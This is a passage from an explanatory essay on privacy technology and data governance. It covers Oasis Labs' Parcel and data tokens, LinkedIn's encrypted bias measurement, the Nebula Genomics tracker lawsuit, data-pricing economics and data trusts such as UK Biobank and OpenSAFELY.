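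A buyer would want to know how PrivateSQL makes this choice, what epsilon it uses and whether several analysts share one budget. A marketplace listing shows only that customers can buy the product. Oasis Labs doesn't appear to have published a customer count or an independent test.

There is even less evidence for the BMW project. Oasis Labs announced that it was working with the carmaker to apply differential privacy to BMW's internal data. The announcement suggests some interest from a large company, but there seems to be no public account of how many queries BMW ran, how accurate the answers were or whether the work went beyond a trial.

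### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn has published much more about a similar system. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity, so it uses BISG to estimate probabilities for the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which someone called Diaz in one California postcode has an 81% chance of being Hispanic. LinkedIn would count that person's result with a weight of 0.81 in the Hispanic average and smaller weights in the averages for other groups, rather than labelling Diaz as Hispanic.

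One team at LinkedIn holds these probabilities and another holds the results of the AI system under test. Each team scrambles the member numbers in both lists with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so each member gets the same code in both lists, and the teams can match rows without seeing who the members are. The first team uses its weights to add up the encrypted results, and the second decrypts only the totals.

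LinkedIn adds noise at the start, to members' self-reported race. It keeps each answer with a probability of about 95% and otherwise swaps it for one of the other five categories. This corresponds to ε = 4.5, or a factor of about 90. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) admit in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that this is high for a stand-alone guarantee. LinkedIn adds no noise to the totals. To prevent tricks like the one on the HIV ward, it relies instead on minimum group sizes and a ban on repeating a measurement with a few people swapped. These rules are sensible but depend on LinkedIn enforcing them.

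The 2024 demonstration did not include the homomorphic encryption. By 2026 the full system was in regular use, and Osoba and colleagues reported results for two ranking systems. They found no significant sign that the first, which ranked members, placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low. The second recommended items, and its quality didn't differ significantly among six racial and ethnic groups.

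These results are reassuring but not conclusive. When BISG can't clearly assign someone to a group, that person counts partly towards every group, which makes real differences look smaller. The second test also left out some US states for legal reasons, and every group's score was less than 80% of the score for the whole test dataset, so the sample was probably unusual.

In the 2024 tests, matching two tables of 20 million rows took under an hour. Debugging was a bigger burden than speed, because testing the two-party software cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable ordinary software.

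Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the system protects members from a curious employee or a careless team, but much less from a decision by the company. Meta's survey divided trust better because it gave outsiders a real part in protecting the answers, though LinkedIn has better evidence that its system works.

### Would people take part?

A voluntary survey also needs willing respondents. He and colleagues recruited 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed 795 responses. They explained how secure computation could check hiring software for bias, then asked participants to rate and choose between possible designs. The scores are average ratings from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), not percentages of people who would agree.

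| Design choice | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76.2 |
| The same, with storage split among several parties | 86.5 |
| Research centre stores the data | 76.9 |
| Commercial company stores the data | 56.7 |
| No payment | 40.3 |
| $5 gift card | 79.9 |

Splitting the data helped, which supports the approach Meta and Oasis Labs took. Participants' preference for research centres also supports it, since three of Meta's four facilitators were universities. But the fourth, Oasis Labs, was the kind of data holder participants liked least.

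When participants ranked the features directly, they put privacy protection first and payment last, but when they chose between complete designs, payment mattered most and privacy protection came fourth. The choices were hypothetical and the participants take online surveys for money, so the study may overstate the effect of payment. Participants also received a careful explanation that someone scrolling through Instagram might not have read.

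Acceptance unexpectedly rose when the system collected more data and used that data to develop hiring software as well as test it. He and colleagues suspect participants thought their data would then contribute more to fairness. If so, a company that asks for sensitive data needs a convincing purpose at least as much as good cryptography.

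## Deciding who may use data: permissions, tokens and data trusts

Respondents in the study by He and colleagues cared a good deal about what a system would do with their data. Enclaves and noise can help enforce a decision about how data is used, but someone has to make that decision first. Parcel, Oasis Labs' data service, left it to the individual, while a data trust leaves it to trustees.

### One file through Parcel

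Oasis Labs' *Running Compute Jobs* explains Parcel with an example in which a company called Acme counts the words in Bob's private recipe. The task is deliberately trivial, but a genome would go through the same steps.

1. Bob uploads the recipe. According to Oasis Labs' *Developer Documentation*, Parcel stores it encrypted, in storage that Oasis manages.
2. Bob creates a "grant", a rule stating who may use the file and on what conditions.
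3. Acme requests a computation. The request names the program, the file and the future owner of the result.
4. A machine with an enclave attests to Parcel which program it is about to run. Parcel checks this against the grant and only then releases the key to the file.
5. The enclave decrypts the recipe, runs the program and saves the result as a new file. Bob owns it, so Acme never sees the count.
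6. A ledger records the access, and Bob can look up the history in an app.

What Acme can do with Bob's file depends on how he words the grant. His first grant names only Acme and the file, and Oasis Labs' *Constraining Data Access* points out that this lets Acme download the recipe. The tutorial then adds a condition that Acme may use the file only in jobs that run a program called bash.

The new grant still looks too loose. Bash runs any command it receives, and the grant restricts neither the command nor who owns the result, so it would apparently let Acme copy the whole recipe into a file that Acme owns. Bob needs a grant that names one exact version of a program that can only count words, and someone competent needs to have read that program.

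Few patients could write rules for how their genome may be used, so Parcel let developers bundle grants into permissions that users could allow or deny. This is convenient, but users must rely on the developer to write suitable rules.

### Selling access with a token

A data token turns permission to use data into something people can trade. In Oasis Labs' *Minting and Trading Data-Backed Tokens*, an artist named Bob hands a digital painting to an escrow account that nobody can log in to, and creates a token whose holder may use the painting. People can then trade the token on Emerald, a part of the Oasis Network that runs ordinary Ethereum-style contracts. A smart contract can carry out delivery and payment at once, so neither the artist nor the buyer has to go first.

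The buyer in this example downloads the painting and can then resell the token. That may be fine for art, but if the token gave access to a genome, every successive buyer could keep a copy. A stricter grant would let token holders run only approved computations on the data.

Even then, the seller can't easily withdraw access. The escrow account exists so that sellers can't take back what they have sold, and it releases the data only when one person holds all the tokens. If Bob sells 100 tokens and one holder refuses to sell theirs back, the data stays in escrow. EU law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and buying back 100 tokens clearly isn't. Oasis Labs also promised some users that they could revoke access completely. An ordinary grant may allow that, but a token that guarantees its buyer access can't also let the seller end that access at will.

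### How many people used Parcel

Oasis Labs' *Partners and New Use Cases Help Fuel Rapid Growth*, an undated announcement apparently from early 2022, gives the best usage figures. It reports more than 20 partner companies, nearly 1 million API calls (requests from other software) in the latest month, about 15,000 enclave jobs a month and close to 1 terabyte of users' data.

The job count, the most informative of these, works out at one job every three minutes, which is modest but well beyond a demonstration. The million API calls a month could come from only 23 apps that each check for new files once a minute, since each would make about 43,000 calls. The list of partners mixes working products with trials. Personal.ai, which builds AI versions of people's memories, was in a controlled test, and the digital art company Bitmark was still connecting its products.

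The largest known collection of personal data came from Genetica, a gene-testing company with a laboratory in Vietnam. Oasis Network's *Q2 2022 Oasis Community Townhall Recap* (2022) reports that Genetica moved 30,000 genetic profiles to Oasis in December 2021. In May 2022, Oasis Network's *Vietnamese Prime Minister and Government Support Genetica and Oasis Labs Partnership* announced a plan to reach 100,000. If all 30,000 profiles were in that one terabyte, they averaged at most 33 megabytes each, which is enough for a list of selected genetic markers but far too little for the raw data of a whole genome. Neither document reports how many researchers used the profiles or what the customers earned, so there is little evidence of demand for the data Genetica supplied.

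Parcel seems to have faded soon afterwards. Oasis Network's *Oasis 2022* (2022) called Sapphire the year's "crown jewel" and did not mention Parcel by name. Oasis Labs last updated the public code that connects apps to Parcel in March 2022, and its examples that October. Socket's *@oasislabs/parcel*, an undated software listing, showed 18 downloads a week. Parcel's manual was still online in August 2026, but that does not prove the service was still running.

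Parcel is very probably no longer an active product, although Oasis Labs doesn't appear to have announced a closure or explained what happened to the genomes. This exposes a weakness in the design, because the ledger can keep recording who owns a file long after the company that stored it stops running the service needed to open it.

### Nebula's website

Nebula Genomics, a DNA-testing company founded by the Harvard geneticist George Church, announced in September 2020 that it would adopt Parcel (The Block, *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs partners with Nebula Genomics*, 2020). According to Help Net Security's *Nebula Genomics gives users ownership of their personal genomic data*, Oasis would check a customer's permission against the ledger before each analysis of their genome. An enclave would do the analysis, and the customer could see a log of every use.

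In October 2024 a customer from Chicago, Antoinette Portillo, sued Nebula over trackers on its website. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Facebook code sent Meta a record of test kit purchases and registrations, along with each customer's Facebook ID, and that Google received similar information. Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did, allegedly sent Microsoft the test results customers viewed, such as a genetic predisposition to ADHD.

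Illinois law protects even the fact that someone has taken a genetic test. It allows damages of at least $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The complaint estimated that the class had "at least thousands" of members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Accused of Sharing DNA Data With Meta, Google For Ads* (2024). At the $2,500 minimum, one negligent violation for each of 2,000 people would cost $5 million, about a third of the $14.6 million that ProPhase Labs paid for Nebula in 2021, according to PrivSource's *ProPhase Labs Acquires Nebula Genomics* (2021).

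In July 2025 the Illinois court moved the case to Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics Online Tracker Suit Transferred to Massachusetts* (2025) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google were "for now" no longer part of it. The court reasoned that Portillo would have known from Nebula's privacy policy that it shared information with third parties. Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics User Can Proceed With Genetic Privacy Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Massachusetts court refused to dismiss the claim in March 2026, finding that Portillo had alleged enough about the data transfers. The court did not decide whether the allegations are true.

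The allegations concern Nebula's website, and the complaint's account of the facts mentions neither Oasis nor Parcel. It is unclear whether Portillo's reports ever went through Parcel. Even if they did, and the enclave and ledger worked perfectly, the enclave would still have to release the ADHD result so that Nebula could show it. Once the customer's browser displayed the result in readable form, a tracker on the same page could read it too. Parcel's log would show one properly authorised analysis. Nebula could easily have removed this risk by keeping trackers off its results pages, but Parcel did not require it to.

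### The case for ledgers and tokens

A company that keeps its own access log can delete embarrassing entries, and so can whoever buys the company. A shared ledger guards against this. The concern about buyers is realistic, since Nebula was sold less than a year after it announced the Parcel partnership.

Rival cryptocurrency exchanges, for example, need such a record. Oasis Labs and Binance built a system for exchanges to share information about thieves while keeping their own data confidential, and no exchange would want a competitor to keep the only log. A hospital that only wants to show patients an honest log could publish one much as Apple does.

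Tokens are also meant to pay people whose data now earns money only for others. Ocean Protocol, which sells access to datasets through similar tokens, aims to spread the benefits of AI by giving people an equal chance to access and profit from data. The goal is fair, and a smart contract can divide a payment among thousands of contributors without a company as intermediary. But He and colleagues' respondents reacted well to a simple gift card, so contributors may not need a cryptocurrency.

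### What a ledger can't fix

A ledger preserves whatever people put on it, including lies. If a clinic uploads a stranger's genome and records that the stranger agreed, the false record of consent becomes permanent. It would help if a laboratory signed each upload to vouch for it, but then everyone would have to trust the laboratory.

Permanence also causes legal trouble. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2025* on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board (2025), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises against storing personal data on a ledger where that conflicts with data protection law. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply. The usual response is to store the data elsewhere and put only a digital fingerprint of it on the ledger, which is largely what Parcel did. However, a permanent record that a particular person authorised a genetic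 analysis can itself be sensitive if anyone can link it to that person. Portillo's complaint treats much the same fact as protected information.

Revoking a grant stops the next training run but does not change a model already trained on the data. Wong (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Governance*, asks how anyone can delete data that a company has used to train a model, or prove that the company has retrained the model without it.

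Paying individuals has an economic problem, too. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show that one person's data can lower the price of another's. In their simplest example, a platform that buys one person's data can predict a share ρ² of the variation in a second person's, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two. If the second person values full privacy at *v*, selling now gives up only what the platform can't already predict, so the lowest price that person would accept is

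*v* × (1 − ρ²).

For example, genetic risk scores for full siblings have a correlation of roughly 0.5. If a woman would want $100 for her score, she would accept 100 × (1 − 0.5²) = $75 after her brother sold his. If she had an identical twin who had sold, the correlation would be 1 and her price would fall to zero. She loses just as much privacy in either case, but her brother's sale accounts for $25 worth of it, and nobody paid her for that. A token market that makes selling easier could increase these uncompensated losses.

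*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) extends this point beyond prices. Companies mostly collect data about one person to learn about others like them. In one example, a photograph of one person's tattoo helps the authorities identify someone else as a suspected gang member. The first person may have consented freely and even been paid, but the second had no say. Better individual consent can't solve this, so Viljoen argues for democratic institutions that weigh the interests of everyone affected.

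This seems to be the most serious objection to Oasis's original idea, because it would hold even if all the technology worked. Token projects respond by letting groups govern data together. GenomicDAO, which planned to launch on the Oasis Network in June 2022, was to let users steer a project on preventing strokes after Covid. But where votes depend on token holdings, a rich investor can outvote the patients, and relatives without tokens have no vote.

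### Tokens and AI

The record of other AI tokens gives little reason to think that Oasis was just unlucky. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Rischan Mafrur (2025) reviewed leading projects and found that most of the computing happened outside the ledger. Many offered much the same service as an ordinary AI provider, with a token added for payment and voting. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun (2025) studied Bittensor, a network that pays people for contributing AI services, and found that rewards depended far more on how many tokens participants had staked than on the quality of their work. They think new reward rules could improve this, so they treat it as a design flaw rather than proof that tokens can't work.

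Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made a more selective case in *The Promise and Challenges of Crypto + AI Applications* (2024). He thought AI programs that take part in blockchain markets were the most promising use, and saw more difficulty in using cryptography to create a single AI that everyone could trust. Attackers can study a public model on their own computers to find inputs that fool it. Hiding the model makes it harder for outsiders to see how it works, and attackers can still probe it with repeated questions. Buterin did not dismiss the idea, partly because the alternative may be a few companies controlling the most important models. This concern is a good reason to continue the research, but it isn't evidence that people want to trade their medical records.

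### How a data trust works

In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool the legal rights they have over their data and choose trustees to exercise them. A founding document sets out the trust's purposes. When a drug company asks to train a model on members' records, the trustees decide whether the project fits those purposes, what the company should pay and what conditions to impose. They can sue the company if it breaks the contract, and the members can sue the trustees if they neglect their duty. People who dislike one trust's policy can move to another.

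A data trust addresses several of the objections to tokens. Trustees can bargain for a whole family or town, so a buyer can't play its members off against one another. They can consider people who never signed up, at least if the trust's founding document requires it. They could also have required a company like Nebula to keep trackers off its results pages, although they would have had to think of this and then check that the company complied.

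### The record of data trusts

Data trusts have had at least as much trouble in practice as Parcel. In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, completed three government-funded pilots, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich, London. The pilots were useful for working out what a data trust would need, but none appears to have become a lasting one.

In Toronto, Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs proposed an "Urban Data Trust" to oversee data from a new neighbourhood full of sensors. It wouldn't have been a trust in the legal sense, and critics objected to a technology company designing its own overseer. Sidewalk Labs gave up the idea in 2019 and the whole project in 2020.

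The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped lead, later backed three more British pilots. One involved family doctors' patient records, another a study of children born in Scotland, and the third the residents of the town of Brixham. These were closer to the original proposal, but they relied on grants, and there is no sign that any reached a large scale. Trustees, lawyers and audits cost money before a trust has anything to offer. Charging for access would raise money, but it would also give trustees a reason to approve requests they should refuse.

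The EU tried regulation instead. Since September 2023, its Data Governance Act has required companies that connect data holders with data users to register. They must stay neutral and may not use the data for their own purposes. Those that help individuals exercise their rights must also act in those people's best interests, much as a trustee would. But few companies registered, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary. This is a poor result by the standard applied to Parcel, which had 15,000 jobs a month for a while.

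UK Biobank shows that independent stewardship can last. It holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers and decides which researchers may use it. Public and charitable funders have supported it for two decades. Legally, it is a charitable company rather than a data trust. Participants can withdraw, but UK Biobank can't undo completed research.

### Combining trusts with privacy technology

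Trustees and enclaves could work well together. Trustees can judge whether a project's purpose is acceptable, which an enclave can't do, but they can't watch every copy of the data. They would approve an exact version of a program, and the enclave would release the data only to that version. The trustees could also set the privacy budget. Bob would no longer have to read code himself, because the trustees, who have a duty to him, would hire someone who could.

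Wong goes further and suggests letting members vote on each use of the data through secure multi-party computation, which would keep individual votes private. This could suit groups such as union members or sex workers, who may be at risk if others learn they belong. Members would need time to vote on technical requests, so most groups would probably still want trustees to make routine decisions.

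OpenSAFELY, a research system developed in Britain during the Covid pandemic, already combines institutional approval with technical limits, without using enclaves or a token. Researchers write their programs using dummy data. The system runs the approved programs where the real records are stored, publishes a log of what ran, and releases results only after staff have checked them. In 2020 Williamson and colleagues used it to study risk factors for Covid deaths in the records of more than 17 million adults. The public health service and the firms that host the records control access, so patients have less say than they would in a real data trust.

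A data trust could copy much of this and add an enclave if its members didn't want to rely on whoever hosts the records. The trust would still need a contract covering what happens to results after they leave the enclave, including which trackers can run on the page that displays them.
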